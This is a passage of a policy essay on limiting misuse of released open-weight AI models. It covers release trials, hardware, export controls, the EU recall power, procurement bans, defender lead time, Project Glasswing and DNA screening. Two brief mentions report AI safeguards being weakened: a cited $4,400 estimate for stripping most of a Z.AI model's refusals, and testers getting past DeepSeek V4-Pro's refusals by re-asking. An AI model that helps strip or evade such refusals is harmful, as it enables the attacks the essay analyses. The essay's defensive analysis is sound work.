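The same reasoning applies to an open release. In an example with invented units, publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and causes 300 units of harm. Releasing it immediately is worth 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5 on average. Never releasing it is worth 0, so with only these two choices the developer should keep the model closed.

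Now suppose that the developer can run a trial first. The trial costs 2 units, detects 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. There is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous and the trial detects it, in which case the developer does not publish. The developer publishes in the other 96% of cases, which adds 0.96 × 10, or 9.6 units. These cases include a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the trial misses it, which subtracts 0.01 × 300, or 3 units. The expected value is therefore 9.6 − 3 − 2 = 4.6 units.

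The trial is valuable here because the release is irreversible. If the developer could recall every copy, and ordinary use would expose 80% of dangerous models before they did any harm, immediate release would be worth 9.6 − 3, or 6.6 units, because the developer would learn the same things without running a trial.

Other assumptions can also reverse the result. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were:

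| Change | Release now | Trial first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | **4.6** | 0 |
| The chance of danger is 0.5% | **8.5** | 7.7 | 0 |
| The release adds only 30 units of harm | **8.5** | 7.3 | 0 |
| The trial detects 40% of dangerous models | −5 | −1.2 | **0** |
| The trial costs 7 units | −5 | −0.4 | **0** |
| The trial rejects half of all safe models | −5 | −0.15 | **0** |

Immediate release is better than a trial when the chance that a model is dangerous is below about 0.9%. Most open-weight models are probably well below that, so putting all of them through a long trial would be wasteful. A trial that detects less than about 48% of dangerous models is worse than not publishing.

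The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to justify. A developer can count the dangerous models that its trial caught but not the ones it missed, and patient attackers may do nothing detectable during the trial. The harm that a release adds is also uncertain, because it depends on what other developers do. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one prevents little harm, so the case for waiting is much weaker.

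## Limiting who can run a released model

Once anyone can download a model, containment can no longer rely on restricting access to the file. Companies and governments can still intervene when people try to run the model, because that takes a machine with enough memory, some skill and money for computing, and many people pay a company to run it for them.

### How much memory a model takes

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means weights. A model runs fastest when all its weights fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplications. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, one trillion parameters take 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires at least seven. An operator would probably use eight, since servers often come with eight and each conversation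 also takes up memory. Twenty billion parameters take only 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good personal computer.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model up to that time (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released that October, has 501 billion (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The last column of this table uses a newer accelerator, Nvidia's B300 from 2025, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

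| Model | Weights at 4 bits each | 80 GB accelerators needed | 288 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 10 GB | 1, or a good personal computer | 1 |
| Beam | About 250 GB | 4 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 | 5 |

The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* But full capacity means serving many users at once, and a criminal group may need only one copy of the model, which it can run on rented hardware. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 18 of them cost about $1,300 a day. The price of the hardware therefore stops few determined people unless the companies that rent it out check their customers.

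### Why the hardware limit weakens

Compression can reduce the memory further. At 2 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take 250 gigabytes and fit on four of the older accelerators. It would probably make more mistakes, which limits how far a model can be compressed.

People can also run a model from slower, cheaper memory. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each fragment of text. At 4 bits per weight, the computer has to read about 11.5 gigabytes per fragment. A desktop computer with enough ordinary memory, reading 100 gigabytes a second, could produce at most nine fragments a second, roughly as fast as a person reads. If Beam used all its weights every time, each fragment would take two and a half seconds. Nine fragments a second is far too slow for a business with thousands of customers, but someone working on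 one target could leave the computer running overnight.

Newer accelerators hold more, as the table shows, but each one also costs more. Hardware does not get cheaper every year, and memory prices rose sharply in the winter of 2025–26. Better small models may matter more in the long run. If a 20-billion-parameter model can eventually do what a trillion-parameter model does now, the hardware limit on that capability disappears.

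Running a released model takes less skill than it used to. Splitting one across 18 accelerators still takes some engineering, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights together with tools for running the model efficiently, according to Feng.

### Companies that run models for other people

A model-serving company runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. Such services are a large part of the market. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 2026 they had about 61% of the usage among its top models, according to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who run models privately, so they don't measure the share of all use that goes through model-serving companies.

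A company that serves a released model to customers can check, monitor and cut off its users much as the developer of a closed model can, and its customer contracts usually give it the authority to do so. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against export controls on models and recommends that policymakers focus more on the firms that provide access to them.

But a customer who loses an account can go to another company. Anthropic faced a similar problem with distillation of its closed models. In October 2026 it reported banning tens of thousands of accounts and said its new system for detecting bulk extraction had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, it also urged other model providers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, because otherwise the activity would move to less protected services. Banned users of open-weight models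 are likely to switch services too, and they can also download the model and run it without a serving company.

Cloud providers rent out computers on which customers can run whatever they like. A provider knows who is paying and how many accelerators they use, but it may not know which model is running or why. It could verify customers' identities, as banks do, and refuse those on a sanctions list. Checks that apply only to very large orders would miss most misuse of a released model. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, but an order for 18 would look ordinary coming from a small company.

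Identity checks also miss people who use someone else's account. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI apparently wanted computing power to resell, and a buyer of stolen access never has to show the provider identification. The checks still make renting riskier for amateurs and give the police a name to start from after an attack.

It is unclear how far the US government can use export law to require such checks. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, as another Lawfare article explains. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this. According to the House China Select Committee, which supports the bill, it would let the Commerce Department restrict access to cloud computing in the same way as exports. This would affect foreign customers of American companies, but not American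 criminals or foreign criminals who rent from companies outside US jurisdiction.

### Export controls after publication

Export controls could apply to a model's weights, to remote use of the model, or to the chips that run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". The weights are no longer one of these, because a licence requirement can delay their first publication but achieves little once people abroad can download them from one another.

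US rules have largely not tried to limit who can run a released model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of very large closed models. It exempted publicly available models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The department later announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The government has also tried to control remote use. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't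 Hold* (2026), the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and seeing a technology briefly does not necessarily count as receiving it. Even if lawful, such an order would do much less to an open-weight model, because an American company serving Kimi K3 could switch off only its own copy.

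Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once and how quickly its companies can train the next model, but it is much less likely to prevent someone from running a single copy. Feng also reports that systems using Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips could already run Kimi K3 when Moonshot published it, so American controls do not cover all the hardware that can run the model.

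Export controls on a company can also fail to restrict access to its models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes it harder for American firms to export to it. The listing does not stop Z.AI from publishing its weights or Americans from downloading them.

### What a recall could mean in Europe

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that sounds closer to eradication. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

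Under the Act's timetable, providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products that may use a model, but not for models themselves. Withdrawal is a measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is a measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definitions apply to models, a provider could probably comply without tracking down every copy, because both definitions refer to what the measure aims to achieve.

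Recalling weights that people have already downloaded might mean that the provider deletes its download page, asks hosting sites and cloud companies to do the same, tells known customers to stop using the model, and offers a safer replacement, since returning the file would achieve nothing.

Article 93 applies to providers, and most people who hold a copy are not providers. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems and could act against a product built on the model, but they would first have to know which model it contained.

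A recall would probably remove a dangerous model from most lawful European products, perhaps within months. It would do little about private copies, and a foreign developer with no European business might ignore a fine.

### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and allowed developers everywhere to use, copy, modify and redistribute them. Some US officials then suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Technology companies campaigned against the restrictions. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models is "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also takes a position between a ban and doing nothing.

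Whom a ban should cover depends on its aim. A government that wants to punish Moonshot for distillation might keep the company's models out of American products, so that Moonshot would lose customers and influence. A government worried about attacks on water companies would care more about who can rent accelerators, because an attacker can use a model without selling a product.

At the time, hacking risk was a weaker argument for a ban than the publicity suggested. Webster writes that an analysis by the US and UK governments rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. But according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had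 restricted access to Mythos Preview only five months earlier because of its hacking ability. A decision not to ban a model because Chinese developers were behind could therefore have been out of date within weeks.

A ban might also violate the First Amendment of the US Constitution, though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

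China could stop its own companies from publishing weights, but Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. A Chinese ban would be more effective than an American one at preventing the next Chinese release, but no more effective against the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models in general nor put their developers on the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Congress was also considering an alternative, a bill that advanced in September and would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

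### Rules for government buyers

Governments have much clearer authority over their own computers. On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is based on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, but it excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

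The DHS order for federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems does not cover private companies or personal use, and third-party products are hard to track (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

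Two proposals in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models associated with ten Chinese companies. CTB with Zhou Zhou writes that the section would also cover derivative models made by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

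Including derivatives in the ban closes a loophole, because a supplier could otherwise alter a banned model slightly and rename it. But the rule would be hard to enforce against a supplier that lies about where its model came from, particularly if the model was distilled from a banned one, because distillation is difficult to prove from the weights.

These rules mainly protect the government from faults or hidden behaviour in the software it uses. They can also influence the wider market, since a company may drop a Chinese model to keep its federal contracts. They do little against deliberate misuse by outsiders, because someone who attacks a federal agency with DeepSeek's model doesn't need a federal contract to do so.

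### What the House committees found

The two House committees published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report does not appear to accuse any of the three of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

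The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Their price, performance and the freedom to adapt them attracted American companies. The top American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

It is hard to know where these models are used. A company can download one without paying its developer or signing a contract, so spending records would be of little help. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

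Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Cursor customers could therefore have used a Chinese model without knowing it, even if they had a rule against it.

The committees propose a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. If researchers found a serious fault in a Moonshot model, a hospital could use such a list to check whether any of its software was affected. Organisations willing to cooperate would then regain one of the conditions of ordinary incident response, a list of affected systems. The proposals would not identify attackers, who have no reason to declare which model they use.

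The committees compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment and can take months to replace. Evidence from DoorDash only partly supports this comparison. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. If a company like DoorDash knows where a model is, replacing it may be much easier than replacing a radio mast.

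The report's 12 recommendations also include an American programme for open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and bans on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China. But one that was equally good at hacking would be just as impossible to recall, and the committees' evidence suggests that its safeguards might not last. They cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

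### Who bears the cost of restrictions

Critics point out that restrictions often miss the people who cause the most concern. An American ban would not apply to a user in another country, and export controls do little about misuse at home, as an article in Just Security argues. The House investigation found an extreme example in Chinese military records. One project, IANS reports, called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection, so no American cloud company could cut off access.

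Supporters can reasonably reply that a rule deterring only amateurs may still prevent many attacks, especially if the amateurs could not have carried them out without the model. But this supports checking the customers of cloud and model-serving companies more than it supports banning products, because a ban mostly affects legitimate businesses such as Airbnb.

Limiting who can run a released model also harms lawful users. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, defeating much of the purpose of open access. Defenders may need the same models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its intruder. In July, a committee aide said the committee's investigation was also examining whether American companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to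 a CNBC story quoted by Slashdot. A general ban would remove the cheap option before an American replacement was ready. Exceptions for security research would help, but a small hospital may not have the staff to apply for one.

Another reason for distrust is that American developers of closed models would gain customers if the government banned their cheapest competitors. Truth on the Market criticises one commercial argument for restriction, that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. A commercial motive does not make a safety claim false, however. It is fairer to judge a rule by whether it would also apply to an American open-weight model with the same dangerous capability. The federal order on DeepSeek fails that test as a measure against misuse, although it may be a sensible precaution against foreign influence on government systems.

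### Which misuse slows down, and for how long

The remaining controls work best against people who depend on a company's servers and against operations that need many accelerators at once. The periods in this table are rough judgements because nobody has measured them.

| Type of user | What would slow them down | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur who uses a model through a website | The serving company filters requests or closes the account | Hours to weeks, until they find another service |
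| A small criminal group that needs a very large model | Cloud providers check customers' identities | Weeks or months, until the group obtains a stolen account or a less careful provider |
| A group running hundreds of copies of a large model at once | Customer checks and a shortage of chips | Months, possibly years |
| Anyone using a model that fits on a personal computer | Almost nothing after the download | None |
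| A government with its own data centres | Chip controls reduce the number of copies it can run | Little delay in running the first copy |

Over several days in autumn 2026, an attacker broke into a number of South Korea's largest financial institutions using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites public reports. If the attacker used the model through an online service, its provider could have noticed the requests and stopped them, but nobody outside could have done so if the model was on the attacker's own machine.

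For users who would have to buy their own hardware, the delay depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a server that can run a dangerous model costs $320,000 and a criminal group can spend $20,000. The price has to halve four times before the group can afford it. If it halves every two years, that takes eight years. If compression and better small models also halve the required hardware every year, the wait falls to about two years and eight months.

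If the group can rent accelerators, it does not have to wait. At $3 an hour for each of eight accelerators, its $20,000 would pay for about 830 hours, or nearly five weeks of continuous use. Customer checks by cloud providers could block the rental, so that the group would again have to wait years, but only if it could not get around the checks.

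## Strengthening the targets of misuse

Customer checks and chip controls delay some people who want to run a dangerous model, but they don't stop someone who already has a copy and a computer that can run it. A water company can still make itself harder to attack no matter who has the weights, as Windows users did when they installed the update that protected against EternalBlue.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking as given that the capability exists and how far it has spread. The paper compares this to climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway. It argues for more adaptation partly because restrictions on access weaken as training gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at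 least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Once weights are released, the first two events have already happened, but people can still act before each of the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

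Suppose a criminal group uses a released model to look for a way into a water company's control system. The company can avoid some attacks by taking the system's login page off the public internet, so the model cannot probe it. If the group gets in through an employee's laptop instead, the company's defences might include a recent software update and a rule that two people must approve any change to the chemical dosing. If the attackers change the dosing anyway, the company can switch to manual control, warn customers and hand out bottled water.

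The same steps apply to biology, although the examples in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* do not include it. Suppose someone follows a model's advice to try to make a dangerous virus. A company that manufactures DNA can prevent this by recognising and refusing an order for the virus's DNA. If the person obtains the virus another way and releases it, good ventilation and existing vaccines reduce the number of first infections. Health services then have to notice the outbreak, treat the sick and perhaps develop a new vaccine.

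Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the steps depend on what a planner counts as the initial harm, and they do not claim that the measures they list are the best ones. The framework is mainly useful for spotting gaps, such as when a water company has spent its whole budget on keeping intruders out and has nobody who can still run the pumps by hand.

Remedies can also run short when many victims need them at once. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms lack the capacity to handle a rise in attacks, which they attribute to AI. Other firms disagree that the industry is struggling. A small company that plans to hire incident responders after an attack may find none available.

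### How far open models trail closed ones

With AI models, defender lead time often starts when the developer of a closed model shows that it can do something dangerous, and ends when an open-weight model can do the same. During that time, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to look for flaws before attackers do. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders this access. Theft of the closed model's weights would shorten the lead time.

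In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of this gap for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compares each model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight would usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

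The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models even when new.

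AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The figure from the ranges is less certain, because there were fewer ranges and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The ranges also had no defenders. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

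Cost was not an obstacle. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked unusually large advances in April 2026. The House committees cited a September rating that put Z.AI's newest model level with Mythos Preview at building exploits, which suggests a gap of about five months. The rating comes from one company and covers only one skill, but the gap fits AISI's range.

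Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models are already extremely useful for many hacking tasks, so restricting the best closed model matters less than it seems. That is fair for ordinary crime, but the best closed models keep improving, and each advance lets defenders find new flaws before open models catch up. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models still trail by four to seven months, one could do the same between April and July 2027.

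### How many flaws stay open

A simple model estimates how many flaws defenders can fix with a lead time of a few months. Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day and fix them at a rate proportional to the number that remain, with a mean time to repair of *T* months. After a lead time of *L* months, the share still open is exp(−*L*/*T*).

With a lead time of six months, 22% of the flaws are still open if repairs take four months on average, and 61% if they take twelve. The table covers other lead times, including the ends of AISI's two ranges.

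| Lead time | Open if the mean repair time is 2 months | Open if it is 4 months | Open if it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14% | 37% | 72% |
| 6 months | 5% | 22% | 61% |
| 7 months | 3% | 17% | 56% |
| 10 months | 1% | 8% | 43% |

Halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the lead time, because only the ratio of the two matters. This is encouraging for defenders, who have more control over how quickly they install updates than over when a company in another country publishes its next model.

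The model leaves out several things, most of which make the real situation worse:

- Some owners are much slower than others. Suppose half of them have a mean repair time of one month and the other half 23 months, which averages twelve. After six months only 39% of the flaws are open, better than the 61% in the table. But after three years 10% are still open, compared with 5% if everyone had the same rate. The NCSC expects attackers to exploit this kind of delay. By 2028, it thinks, they will probably be using AI on a large scale against known flaws in old technology that essential services depend on, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.
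- Programmers keep writing new flaws. If 100 appear every month and the mean repair time is four months, about 400 are open at any moment, however long the lead time is.
- An attacker may need only one flaw. If a company has ten, and each independently has a 22% chance of still being open, the chance that at least one is open is 92%.
- Someone has to find a flaw, check it and write a fix before owners can install anything. The model treats all this as a single step.
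- Flaws differ in importance. A company that fixes the most dangerous ones first, or puts a firewall in front of the rest, is safer than its share of open flaws suggests.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried to use a lead time in this way. On April 7, 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain it.

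The results so far depend on who is counting. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by November 2, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

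| Status in the ledger | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

About 4% of the flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed, not counting duplicates and withdrawn findings. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed.

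The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. Anthropic (2026) reports on its dashboard that it has disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knows of 629 that maintainers have patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, a German article, that the 629 include every finding for which a project has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Neither count covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which may be the larger part of the project's benefit. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, although its numbers are correct.

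Even Anthropic's higher count suggests slow repair. On May 22 its dashboard listed 1,596 disclosed flaws. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws on that list, 61% of the list would still have been open more than five months later. At a constant repair rate, that implies a mean repair time of at least eleven months, close to the slowest column in the table above. The true figure could be lower if Anthropic has missed some fixes, or if maintainers decided some flaws did not need fixing. This estimate covers only the time to publish a fix, which users then have to install.

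A model produces findings faster than people can check them. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Some of these reports waste the recipients' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

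Most maintainers of open-source software have little time to spare. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* estimates that the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities will add about 100,000 entries in 2026. Many of these vulnerabilities affect open-source projects, where the people who check the reports and write the fixes are mostly unpaid volunteers.

Repair can go much faster when a project has paid staff and receives reports they can use. Anthropic describes an earlier search of nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code, which led to 112 reports to Mozilla, its developer. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148 and planned to fix the rest in later versions. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

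Others are now putting more work into checking and fixing. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the software company Red Hat has fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project. These reports and fixes are useful, but few compared with a catalogue that grows by 100,000 entries a year.

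VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the project's importance is exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if defenders were finding and fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them.

### Attackers who use cheap open models

For most of 2026, security agencies warned about AI-assisted attacks that had not yet occurred in large numbers. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). David Chismon of the NCSC expected attackers to benefit more at first because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. A criminal can run an AI agent on a hospital's network without caring what it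 breaks, but the hospital's own technicians can't take that risk.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said on November 24 it had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security teams originally built them to test their own defences. The NCSC said attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

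The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks search exhaustively and quickly, so a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can take them only minutes to find. They are also noisy on a network, which makes them easy to detect for now.

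The victims could have fixed these weaknesses long before September, so they did not need a few more months to prepare for a new capability. The flaws that matter most for organisations like them take a very long time to repair, and an extra month or two before the next open-weight release would help them little. Lead time is more useful to organisations that already install updates promptly.

The NCSC does not say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones, so it is hard to tell how much the released weights contributed. If every open model had disappeared in August, some of the attackers would presumably have paid a reseller.

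### Biological threats

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but immunising people against a new disease takes much longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and almost eleven months passed before Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine that had completed a large trial. That was very fast by historical standards, and manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses. International health organisations have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

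The exponential model does not describe vaccine development well. Owners fix computers one by one, so some are safer after a week, but a vaccine that takes eleven months to develop protects nobody until it is ready. Defenders would have to start developing it long before the threat appears, and they may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

Attackers are slower too, because someone who gets advice from a model still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and experiments fail. This gives defenders time, and the need for physical materials gives them places to intervene. AISI's estimate of four to seven months doesn't apply here, because it covers only cyber skills.

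The best-known place to intervene is the purchase of DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. These checks work the same way whether the customer got their instructions from a model or a textbook.

The law on screening DNA orders is weak. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with government funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the office missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required all DNA manufacturers to screen, although members of Congress had introduced bills that would. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a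 legal duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it takes effect.

Screening also has gaps where companies already do it. A customer refused by one company can try another that does not screen, and some laboratories can make DNA with their own machines. In a test MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped parts of the 1918 influenza virus to a buyer who disguised the orders.

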